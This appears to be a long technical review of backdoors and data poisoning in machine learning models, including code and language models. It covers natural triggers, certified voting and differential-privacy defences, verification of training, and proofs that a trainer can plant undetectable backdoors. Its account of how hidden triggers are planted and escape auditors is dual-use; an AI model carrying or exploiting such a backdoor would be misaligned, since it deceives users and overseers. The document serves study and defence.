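Whether a trigger is secret affects who has the advantage more than how much harm it can do. An attacker who plants a backdoor already knows the trigger, while the defender has to search for it. If the trigger arose naturally, both have to search, and the defender can do so before releasing the model. But any number of attackers can search too, and they may not need the model itself. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5 and searched the imitation for four triggers. One also worked 12% of the time on GPT-3.5, two worked only on the imitation, and the fourth failed even on the imitation.

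The most important difference is that an attacker who poisons a model can choose both the trigger and the behaviour, while one who relies on natural backdoors is limited to those the model already has. For example, slightly warping an image works as a planted trigger but rarely as a natural one. Nearly all the natural triggers in these studies switch a model between answers it already gives, and none produces a new behaviour like the attacker's command in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

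Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, use the word "backdoor" even more broadly. With only black-box access, they searched for changes to photographs of faces that made an explicit-image filter respond differently to different demographic groups. An attacker could then use the filter to sort people by group. This misuses what the model has learned, but it fits the definition of a backdoor poorly because the trigger does not make the model give an answer the attacker chose.

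A small, meaningless pattern that sends most inputs to one wrong class fits the definition, whether or not anyone planted it. The 2022 study found that such patterns are common in ordinary image classifiers and that some exist in text classifiers. A trigger that works 3% of the time, or one that a person would also take as evidence for that class, is better described as an ordinary error. The evidence does not show that every useful model contains a natural backdoor, and hardly anyone has looked for one in large language models.

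### Would better data remove these triggers?

If natural triggers come from accidental correlations, more varied data should weaken them. A model trained on many images of military bases with football pitches would be less likely to label such bases schools. The 2022 study suggests using more diverse data, but neither that study nor the one by Chen and colleagues trained a model on corrected data and searched it again. Chen and colleagues removed biased words from the triggers, not from the training set. Some correlations also have to stay, because a model that ignored the word "close" would be worse at describing code, and one that ignored tennis balls would be worse at recognising them.

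Researchers have tested further training on the triggers they found. This method, which Chen and colleagues call unlearning, uses examples that contradict the link between the trigger and its target label. Chen and colleagues compared it with four defences designed for planted backdoors. The table shows the attack success rate in defect detection.

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
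| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Removing clusters of suspicious training examples | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Removing training examples with unusual words | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| Changing the training loss | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| Cleaning inputs before use | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Unlearning had little effect on accuracy, but the test favoured it because the triggers came from the same search method that unlearning relies on. Unlearning cannot remove a trigger that the search has missed. When Chen and colleagues restarted their search without the words they had already used, they found new triggers that were about as effective, so a defender who removes one set may leave many others.

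The 2022 study tried a broader version on an image classifier, generating new triggers throughout the retraining. Training against small patches reduced their success rate from 95.0% to 26.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 91.0%. But changes of style still worked 73.3% of the time, and replacing half of the image always worked. Training against changes to colour and style stopped colour filters completely, but small patches still worked 82.1% of the time.

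General adversarial training, which does not target particular triggers, reduced accuracy more. The researchers examined five ImageNet models that had undergone it at different strengths. The most strongly trained model is the only one for which they report that the search needed a patch larger than the limit. It classified 56.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary model.

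## Training methods that limit what poisoned data can do

Some training methods limit how much a small number of examples can change the model's answers, so they don't need to recognise poisoned examples, as a filter does, or find the trigger, as a search does. The strongest of them are certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a given prediction. The proofs hold for any kind of poison, but they cover only small attacks, and the methods usually reduce accuracy.

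### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ separate groups and trains one network on each. Each network votes on the class of an input, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order.

A hash function assigns each example to a group using a number computed from the example's content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and use the remainder after dividing by $k$. An attacker who adds an example therefore changes only one group. If the group depended on the example's position in the dataset, one insertion near the start could move every later example to a different group. Training also has to be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort each group and fix the random seed.

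In the worst case, one poisoned example moves one vote from the winning class $c$ to a rival $c'$. The winner loses a vote and the rival gains one, so the gap shrinks by two. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$, the prediction is safe from up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\,(n_{c'} + t_{c'})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples, where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may belong to a different group.

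Suppose 1,000 sub-models vote 700 to 300, and each poisoned example can change at most one vote. After 199 poisoned examples, the vote is at worst 501 to 499, so the answer stays the same. One more could produce a tie, which the other answer may win. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a simple backdoor. An answer needs more than 750 votes to be certain of surviving that many poisoned examples, and even a unanimous vote is certain to survive only 499.

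The defender can compute the certificate without knowing whether the data contains poison, because it comes from the votes of the possibly poisoned ensemble. It guarantees that removing up to $r$ poisoned examples would not have changed the answer, but not that the answer is right.

This also works for an input that carries a trigger if the trigger would fail without poisoned data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* assumes. A natural backdoor breaks this assumption, because the ensemble trained on clean data would give the same wrong answer.

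Another type of certificate also assumes a limit on the trigger. Randomised smoothing trains on many random variations of the dataset, adds noise to the input at test time, and averages the answers, so small changes have little effect. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker alters, how far each one changes, and how far the trigger changes the test input. The certificate also covers a natural trigger within the last limit, but a large sticker may exceed it.

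### What the vote costs

More sub-models allow larger certificates, but each learns from less data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the largest number of added or removed training examples at which at least half of the test images still had a correct, certified answer.

| Dataset | Sub-models | Accuracy of one sub-model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
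|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a network can learn something useful from 20 examples, and voting among sub-models corrects most of its mistakes. Photographs are harder, and with 50 sub-models the vote was right only 70% of the time. The guarantee covered nine changes in a training set of 50,000. Using 250 sub-models lowered both figures because their predictions differed too much.

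The method loses much less accuracy if the attacker can only falsify labels. All sub-models can then share visual features learned from all the unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be split among them. With 1,000 sub-models, this version classified 89.0% of the photographs correctly and withstood 392 false labels. But it requires trustworthy images, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who adds pictures of stop signs with stickers.

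Recent work improves the method without removing the trade-off. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates the most damage false labels could do, using white-box information about the sub-models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to data in which the examples are linked, such as papers that cite each other. When the data was simply split into more than about 30 groups, each group had so few links that the vote was less accurate than a model that ignored links. An improved version restored accuracy to 70–80%.

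### Why voting is hard for language models

Splitting the pretraining data of a language model would make it much less capable. If Souly and colleagues had split the data for their largest model into 1,000 groups, each group would have contained about 260 million tokens. By their rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains further problems that arise when generating text. Each token depends on the ones before it, so changing one early vote can change the whole answer. If the sub-models vote on each token in turn, all of them have to finish one token before any can start the next. If they vote on whole phrases instead, slight differences in wording split the vote.

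Ghitu and Wicker trained ensembles of 20 language models on human preferences between answers. With plain voting, they could guarantee that one poisoned example would leave about the first six tokens unchanged, on average. With nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered less than one token on average.

Many changes of wording are harmless, so the paper also certifies a weaker property, that poison cannot make the ensemble produce a particular harmful output. Forcing a particular output takes more poisoned examples than changing the answer. In the vote of 700 to 300, an attacker has to move at least 350 votes to bring a third answer that nobody voted for level with the leader, compared with 200 for the runner-up.

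Researchers tested an ensemble defense on agents that choose among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 examples into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble choose another valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the copies in parallel would remove the delay.

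The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could influence every vote.

Voting can also help against attacks too large for any certificate to cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with an existing attack, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models but less than 6% on ensembles of 20. However, an attacker who knew about the vote might design the poison differently.

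### How much poison any learner can tolerate

These results could reflect a poor method, so it helps to know how well the best possible method could do. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who knows which input the model will have to classify and can replace a fraction $\eta$ of the training set. They prove that if some rule in the learner's class is always correct, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to $\eta d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class.

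Partition-and-vote training limits what poisoned data can do by splitting the training examples into groups, training a sub-model on each group, and taking a vote among the sub-models. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, so $\eta$ is 0.1%. The learner makes seven times as many groups as there are poisoned examples, which gives 700 groups of about 143. The attacker can corrupt at most a seventh of the sub-models, so the vote fails only if many of the others are also wrong. With a good learning rule, each sub-model trained on clean data has an error proportional to $d$ divided by the size of its group, and therefore to $\eta d$.

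No learner can do much better. Suppose the data includes $d$ kinds of input whose labels are unrelated, each making up a fraction $\eta$ of the data. An attacker who knows which kind will come up can replace all the examples of that kind, so the learner has to guess its label. Together these kinds make up a fraction $\eta d$ of all inputs, and they resemble the rare cases in Feldman's argument.

This limit applies to errors on normal inputs in the worst case for each class of models. It does not show that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a particular task. The matching guarantee also does not ensure that the sub-models agree on inputs with a trigger, so the certificates for those inputs could be small.

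Poison does more damage when even the best rule makes mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues show that an attacker can then force any deterministic learner to at least about twice the error of the best rule. When the evidence for two answers is almost balanced, a few changed examples can change the learner's answer. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues prove in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) that randomised learners can do better. The smallest additional error these learners can guarantee is about $\sqrt{\eta d}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If $d$ is 10 and $\eta$ is 0.01%, this is about 3%, compared with 0.1% for $\eta d$.

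### The lethal dose conjecture

The VC dimension describes a class of models, but some tasks are easier than others for the same class. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) therefore propose a limit that depends on the task. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence with a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. With 50,000 training examples, the limit would be around 50 if the task needs 1,000 clean examples and around 500 if it needs 100.

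Intuitively, if $N/n$ of $N$ examples are poisoned, a random sample of $n$ will contain one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs $n$ examples can hardly avoid poisoned ones.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three idealised tasks:

- **Naming groups.** The learner can already sort inputs perfectly into $k$ groups and only has to learn each group's label. This takes a number of examples proportional to $k$, and poisoning a fraction of the data proportional to $1/k$ defeats any defence.
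- **Memorizing unrelated labels.** With $m$ possible inputs whose labels have nothing to do with each other, the two quantities are proportional to $m$ and $1/m$.
- **Separating Gaussian clouds.** An input almost as close to the wrong cloud's centre as to the right one takes more examples to classify, and proportionally less poison is enough to change the answer.

The proofs also require the learner to get its labels from the training data and treat them symmetrically. The conjecture remains unproved for real photographs and text. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) adds that the conjecture may overstate the threat from attacks on many inputs at once, because each input might need different poison. A backdoor partly avoids this problem for the attacker, since many inputs can share one trigger.

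If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote training is already optimal up to a constant factor. A defender can make about $N/n$ groups of $n$ examples, and overturning a clear majority vote then takes a number of poisoned examples proportional to $N/n$. The way to tolerate more poison is to find a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the sub-models more varied versions of their training images. The number of poisoned examples the defense was certified to tolerate roughly doubled on CIFAR-10, where the sub-models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, and more than tripled on traffic signs.

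The ability to learn from few examples does not by itself protect a single model. A network that learns a road sign from a few pictures may learn the attacker's sticker just as quickly, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models learned a difficult backdoor more readily from the same poisoned data. Voting among models trained on separate groups of data helps because poison in one group cannot influence the models trained on the others.

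Voting also makes a larger dataset harder to poison. The defender could split the larger dataset into more groups of the same size, so the attacker would need proportionally more poisoned examples. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, larger datasets were not harder to poison under ordinary training.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also limits the influence of individual examples, but it was designed to protect the people whose data a model learns from. It requires that the result of training stay almost equally likely if one example changes. According to *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), a training algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any datasets $D_0$ and $D_1$ that differ in at most one example and any set of outcomes $O$,

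$$\Pr[A(D_0) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_1) \in O] + \delta.$$

The outcome could be that the trained model obeys a trigger, and the probability is taken over the randomness of training. If $k$ examples differ, $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and $\delta$ is multiplied by $(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$, as *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) sets out.

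Suppose a model trained on clean data responds to the trigger with a probability of 0.1%, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. Ignoring $\delta$, one poisoned example can raise that probability to at most 0.27%, and five can raise it to at most 15%. For seven, the formula gives 110%, so it no longer limits the probability. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, this happens at 70 examples. To keep the bound under 100% for 250 examples, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.028, far stricter than the values of 1 or more that are common in practice.

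Networks are usually given this guarantee by training them with a modified form of gradient descent, which limits how much each example can change the weights and then adds random noise. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes evidence that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions, so the limit and the noise reduce their influence. Both steps also reduce the influence of the rare examples that Feldman was concerned about.

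An attack can fail even when the theoretical guarantee is empty. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) tested attacks and found that private learners resisted them better than the theory predicts, although attacks with enough poisoned data still succeeded. Part of this gap comes from imprecise analysis. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) analyses private training more precisely and certifies more predictions than earlier work. Its certificates also cover attacks that change both the training data and the test input, but weaken with each pass over the training data.

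### Checking what the trainer did

Voting and differential privacy protect an honest trainer from bad data, but a user who buys a model also needs evidence that the trainer was honest. Part of that evidence is data provenance, a record of where the training data came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes provenance from a proof of training. Provenance can show which datasets the trainer was allowed to use, while a proof can show which batches and updates went into the model. Neither shows that the data was clean. If the training data includes a web page that an attacker poisoned, an accurate record will list the page but won't reveal the poisoning.

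A zero-knowledge proof can convince a user that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. Proving all of training this way has been too slow for large models. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) cites a system that needed 22 minutes for a single batch of 16 inputs on an image network. Its own method instead removes the small numerical differences between graphics processors so that an auditor can repeat the training reliably. In June 2026, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still described proofs of training as prototypes. *ZKPROV* (2025) has the narrower aim of linking a model to an approved dataset without proving how the training was done.

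Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, greatly reduced the computation needed to check what data a model was trained on. Their system records fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after each update. Each record depends on the previous one, so an altered record no longer matches those that follow. The system then repeats a random sample of the updates to check whether the recorded data produces the recorded weights. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% longer. Repeating 1% of the updates almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier poisoning attacks had needed.

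Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the training run, but Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with four batches of poisoned examples. If each update has an independent 1% chance of being repeated, a trainer who falsifies only four updates will escape detection 96% of the time. Catching such a trainer with 99% probability would require repeating about two thirds of all updates. The fast version of the system also assumes that the trainer cannot forge the behaviour of a disguised program that signs the records.

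Repeating updates does not reveal whether the trainer tampered with the random numbers, because every calculation is still correct. Such tampering is enough to plant the white-box backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The paper lists three remedies: the user can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they were drawn correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, provided at least one is honest.

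Some training methods use public randomness to choose batches. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the latest block of a blockchain, which nobody can predict. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a model has forgotten certain data, also uses publicly verifiable randomness. Choosing batches this way makes it harder to plant a backdoor through the order of the data, but the initial weights need the same protection. The trainer should also have to fix the data and code before learning the seed, or they could adapt the data to it.

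| Route of entry | What limits or closes it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public data | Voting or differential privacy | Attacks above the certified number |
| Data secretly added by the trainer | Proof of the training data | A few false updates that the checks miss |
| Tampered initial weights or data order | Public randomness, with proof of its use | Data chosen after the seed is known |
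| Edits to the finished weights | Proof that the weights match the training record | Edits to a copy that the user does not check |
| Tampered compiler or hardware | None of these methods | The whole attack |

All of these measures need the trainer's cooperation. Someone who downloads a finished model without a training record can only examine the model itself.

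## Proofs that a tampered model can pass for an honest one

For some neural networks, nobody who examines the finished model can tell whether its trainer planted a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved several versions of this claim since 2022. All of the proofs assume a dishonest trainer, and those that hold even when the examiner can read the weights apply only to unusual networks.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to people the bank would have turned down.

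### What "undetectable" means

Training uses random numbers, so an honest trainer could return any one of many models, and so could a dishonest one. A detector $D$ receives a single model and outputs 1 if it judges that someone tampered with it. Its advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(D) = \big|\Pr[D(M_{\text{tampered}}) = 1] - \Pr[D(M_{\text{honest}}) = 1]\big|.$$

A detector with an advantage of 0 does no better than a coin flip. If half of the models come from a dishonest trainer, a detector with an advantage of 0.1 is right 55% of the time.

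A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. A detector with unlimited time might still succeed. Proofs of undetectability rely on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, and show that a successful efficient detector would solve that problem.

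Statistical undetectability covers all detectors, however slow. It requires the highest advantage any detector can reach, called the total variation distance between honest and tampered models, to approach zero as the networks grow. This definition does not assume that any problem is hard to solve. It neither implies the computational definition nor follows from it. The computational definition covers only efficient detectors, while the statistical one lets the distance approach zero slowly, so an efficient detector can keep a small advantage that the computational definition would not allow.

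### Hiding a backdoor from queries and from readers of the weights

The broadest theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* is about black-box access, where users can query a model but not inspect it. It assumes the existence of secure digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Much of internet security already depends on them. Under this assumption, a trainer can turn any classifier into a backdoored version without needing the training data, and no efficient user will find an input on which the two versions differ. Both versions therefore do equally well in any test of accuracy.

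The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing examples of its use does not help anyone else use it. A loan applicant who has seen many altered applications, including ones they picked themselves, still cannot alter a new one to trigger the backdoor.

Customers who can use a classifier only over the internet have this kind of access, so they cannot rule out a backdoor by testing the model. The guarantee does not extend to users who can read the weights, since they may be able to see the changes there.

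For white-box access, the paper proves that no efficient detector can tell an honest network from a tampered one under two training methods. The detector sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer reports having used. Both methods produce networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features, and training only decides how much each feature counts. In one method the features are wave-shaped functions of the input, called random Fourier features. In the other they are ReLU units, which output zero for negative numbers and leave positive ones unchanged.

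The theorem for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find two points that are very close together. The theorem for ReLU networks assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. That problem is to detect whether a group of people who all know each other has been added to a random network of acquaintances.

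The paper concludes that under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is right for users who can only send queries, but for users who have the weights, the theorems support it only for these two simple kinds of network.

The theorems also imply that if a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor, an auditor who sees only the finished model cannot certify that it has no adversarial examples. Suppose an ideal training method always returned a model without adversarial examples. A trainer who could plant an undetectable backdoor under that method could produce a second model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could tell the two models apart.

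### Honest models that are already unreadable

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks trained by any method, provided that honest trainers also obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs with similar computing resources but is very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate its network to protect trade secrets or private training data.

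The theorem uses a strong form of program obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. If such obfuscation is possible, and some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a trainer can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

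Cryptographers showed in 2021 that such obfuscation follows from well-founded assumptions, but the known methods are far too slow for practical use. Requiring obfuscation also makes white-box access much less useful, because obfuscation is meant to stop people from learning anything by reading the program. A user who receives an obfuscated network has the weights but can do little with them. Ordinary networks do not contain obfuscated circuits, and a cautious buyer could refuse one that did.

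Kalavasis and colleagues think white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to exist for every training procedure, so they restrict the theorem to obfuscated models. They also extend it to language models. The tiny numerical changes that activate their other backdoors can't be made to text, so this version assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

### Deep networks with a random first layer

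*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, published in July 2026 by Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa, needs no obfuscation and covers networks with many layers. The networks have to meet three constraints:

- The first layer turns the $n$ numbers of the input into a smaller set of $m$ numbers, using random weights drawn from a bell curve. Training never changes these weights.
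- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. Together they multiply the distance between any two points by at least $\alpha$ and at most $\beta$. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ is called the distortion.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each constraint has some precedent. Random compression is an established way to shrink data while roughly keeping the distances between points. Other researchers have limited how much networks can stretch distances, to make the networks more robust to adversarial examples. Computers also store all data with limited precision.

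The trigger in this paper is a secret pattern that changes all $n$ numbers in an input but barely changes the model's output. By contrast, most triggers change the output a lot by changing the input only slightly. The pattern changes each number by only 1, but the trainer can add a multiple of it to change the input more. Two inputs that are far apart then produce almost the same output.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa suggest that an attacker could use this to cause false alarms or missed detections in sensitive systems. The trainer has less control than in the loan example. The two inputs must differ by the secret pattern, so the trainer cannot freely choose which two pictures the model confuses or what answer it gives. The paper leaves open whether a trainer could gain stronger forms of control.

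### How well the tampering is hidden and what the trainer gains

The paper measures the trainer's advantage over everyone else by a ratio called the backdoor strength. Suppose the trigger moves the output by at most $\delta_0$, and no efficient search without the key can find two different inputs whose outputs lie within $\delta_1$ of each other. The strength is $\delta_1/\delta_0$, and the backdoor is useful only if this is above 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem gives

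$$\text{distance} \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}, \qquad \text{strength} \gtrsim \frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If the first layer compresses an input of $n$ = 1,000,000 numbers to $m$ = 10,000, the distance is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, so even a detector with unlimited computing power is right at most 55% of the time. The other formula starts from $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{nm} = 100{,}000$ gives a strength of about $10^{25}$ before accounting for the distortion. These figures are rough because the theorem does not specify the constants, and the logarithmic factor omitted here would roughly double the distance.

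Distortion can greatly reduce the strength. The leaky ReLU, a common type of unit, multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 and leaves positive ones alone, so each layer can multiply the distortion by 100. In this example, 12 layers reduce the guaranteed strength from $10^{25}$ to about 10, and 13 layers leave no guarantee. Stronger compression offsets this. If $m$ is 1,000 instead of 10,000, $2^{n/m}$ rises to about $10^{301}$ and the distance falls to about 0.03, but the network must then work with a much shorter summary of each input.

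The bound on the distance is close to the best possible, because a simple test nearly reaches it. The test sums the squares of all the first-layer weights. In the example, the layer has 10 billion weights, and an honest layer gives a total of about 10 billion, with a standard deviation of about 141,000. Tampering lowers the expected total by about 10,000, only 7% of a standard deviation, so a detector that uses this test on one model is right about 51.4% of the time.

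However, the test becomes more accurate when it combines evidence from many models. If a company tampered independently with every model it sold, the same test would need about 2,200 of them to reach 95% accuracy. A regulator with access to all the company's models might therefore detect tampering that a single buyer probably couldn't.

Honest networks of this kind almost certainly contain such patterns too. A detector with unlimited computing power could find one by trying every possibility, but this would not show that anyone had tampered with the model. The dishonest trainer differs from everyone else only in knowing one of the patterns. The patterns in honest networks are triggers that nobody planted, much like those in the studies of natural backdoors. An ordinary search finds the triggers in those studies' image classifiers, but no efficient search can find them here if the assumption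 about lattices is correct.

Because only the trainer knows the pattern, the trainer can also use it to prove who made the model. Once the trainer reveals the pattern, anyone can check with two queries that the outputs nearly match. A zero-knowledge proof would let the trainer prove this repeatedly without revealing the pattern.

### Experiments with clothing images and random matrices

The researchers planted the backdoor in a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. A simple classifier using these embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can still be useful under the constraints. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they made the pictures greyer to leave room for the trigger.

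With the trigger, a picture and its altered copy could have embeddings several orders of magnitude closer together than those of two ordinary pictures of the same type of clothing. How close depended on how much risk of detection the researchers accepted. The network compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and at that size the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Leaving out constants, the distance in the theorem is 0.57 and the strength it guarantees is below 0.02. The experiment shows that the trigger works but not that the tampering is undetectable, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

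The researchers also tested how hard it is to match the trigger without knowing it. They planted a trigger in a single random layer with 100 inputs and ran three search methods on the layer. The table shows how far the layer's output moved for the planted trigger and for the best pattern any search found.

| Outputs of the layer | Planted trigger | Best pattern found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00000000016 | 0.03 | 190 million |
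| 20 | 0.00000000026 | 0.09 | 350 million |
| 30 | 0.00000000033 | 0.13 | 390 million |

The searches used only patterns that change each number by at most 1. Earlier work suggests that allowing changes of up to 128 would help by a factor of at most 128, and the trainer would still have an advantage of more than a million times. LLL, a standard algorithm for lattice problems, can recover a planted trigger if the trigger's effect on the output is extremely small, but in tests with up to 50 inputs it failed once the effect was large enough.

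These triggers are far stronger than the theorem allows at this size. An honest layer with 100 inputs would almost certainly contain no pattern with such a small effect, so a detector with unlimited time could recognise the tampering. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa think it plausible that efficient detectors would still fail, but have not proved it. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual in the weights of the layer with 30 outputs.

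### Which models and attackers the theorems cover

All these theorems concern a dishonest trainer, and none shows that an outsider could plant an undetectable backdoor by poisoning the data. The 2026 construction, like the white-box ones of 2022, needs only tampered random numbers, so the remedies in the previous section would prevent it too.

The networks in the white-box theorems also differ from those in common use. Large language models train all their layers, including the first. Even an ordinary image classifier with ten classes breaks the constraints of the 2026 theorem, because a later layer has to compress its internal numbers into ten outputs, which does not preserve distances. The researchers therefore tested embeddings.

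Newer work is moving towards practical models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes two May 2026 papers on image classifiers, neither of which offers statistical undetectability. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives a computational guarantee for classifiers that are already trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that its backdoors survived several defences in experiments.

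An undetectable backdoor can be useless to its owner. According to the 2026 paper, this is true of the 2022 construction for random Fourier features, whose strength is below 1. The proof that nobody can detect the tampering still holds, but anyone can efficiently find adversarial examples for the tampered network that are stronger than those the secret key provides. The 2022 paper did not compare the key's adversarial examples with those anyone could find. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn later pointed out the problem to the 2026 team.

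### Do the lattice results of November 2026 weaken the proofs?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, including a new quantum attack found by one of its AI models. Two of the theorems assume that lattice problems are hard, so an attack on lattices could in principle undermine those theorems. The table shows what each result depends on.

| Result | What the detector sees | Assumption behind undetectability | Assumption behind the trainer's advantage |
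|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier (2022) | Answers to queries | Digital signatures | Digital signatures |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard | No real advantage |
| One-hidden-layer ReLU networks (2022) | Weights and training data | Planted clique is hard | Not analysed |
| Obfuscated networks (2024) | Weights | Obfuscation and one-way functions | Obfuscation and one-way functions |
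| Deep networks with a random first layer (2026) | Weights | None | Lattice problems are hard |

The new attack applies to structured lattices, whose additional algebraic pattern makes encryption faster but can also help attackers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the attack as a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, a structured family that underlies several US encryption standards. The group is a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

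The backdoor theorems rely on general lattices, which lack this pattern. Anthropic told the Cryptography Incident Review Group that it had found no better quantum attacks on systems built on general lattices, and no better attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream systems built on either kind of lattice. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical case for general lattices, and the group calls this meaningful evidence for their security. Anthropic said in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) that it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in general ones.

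The theorems also cover only detectors and searches that run on ordinary computers, so a quantum algorithm would not contradict them even if it worked on general lattices. This one is also very far from practical use. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the algorithm would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

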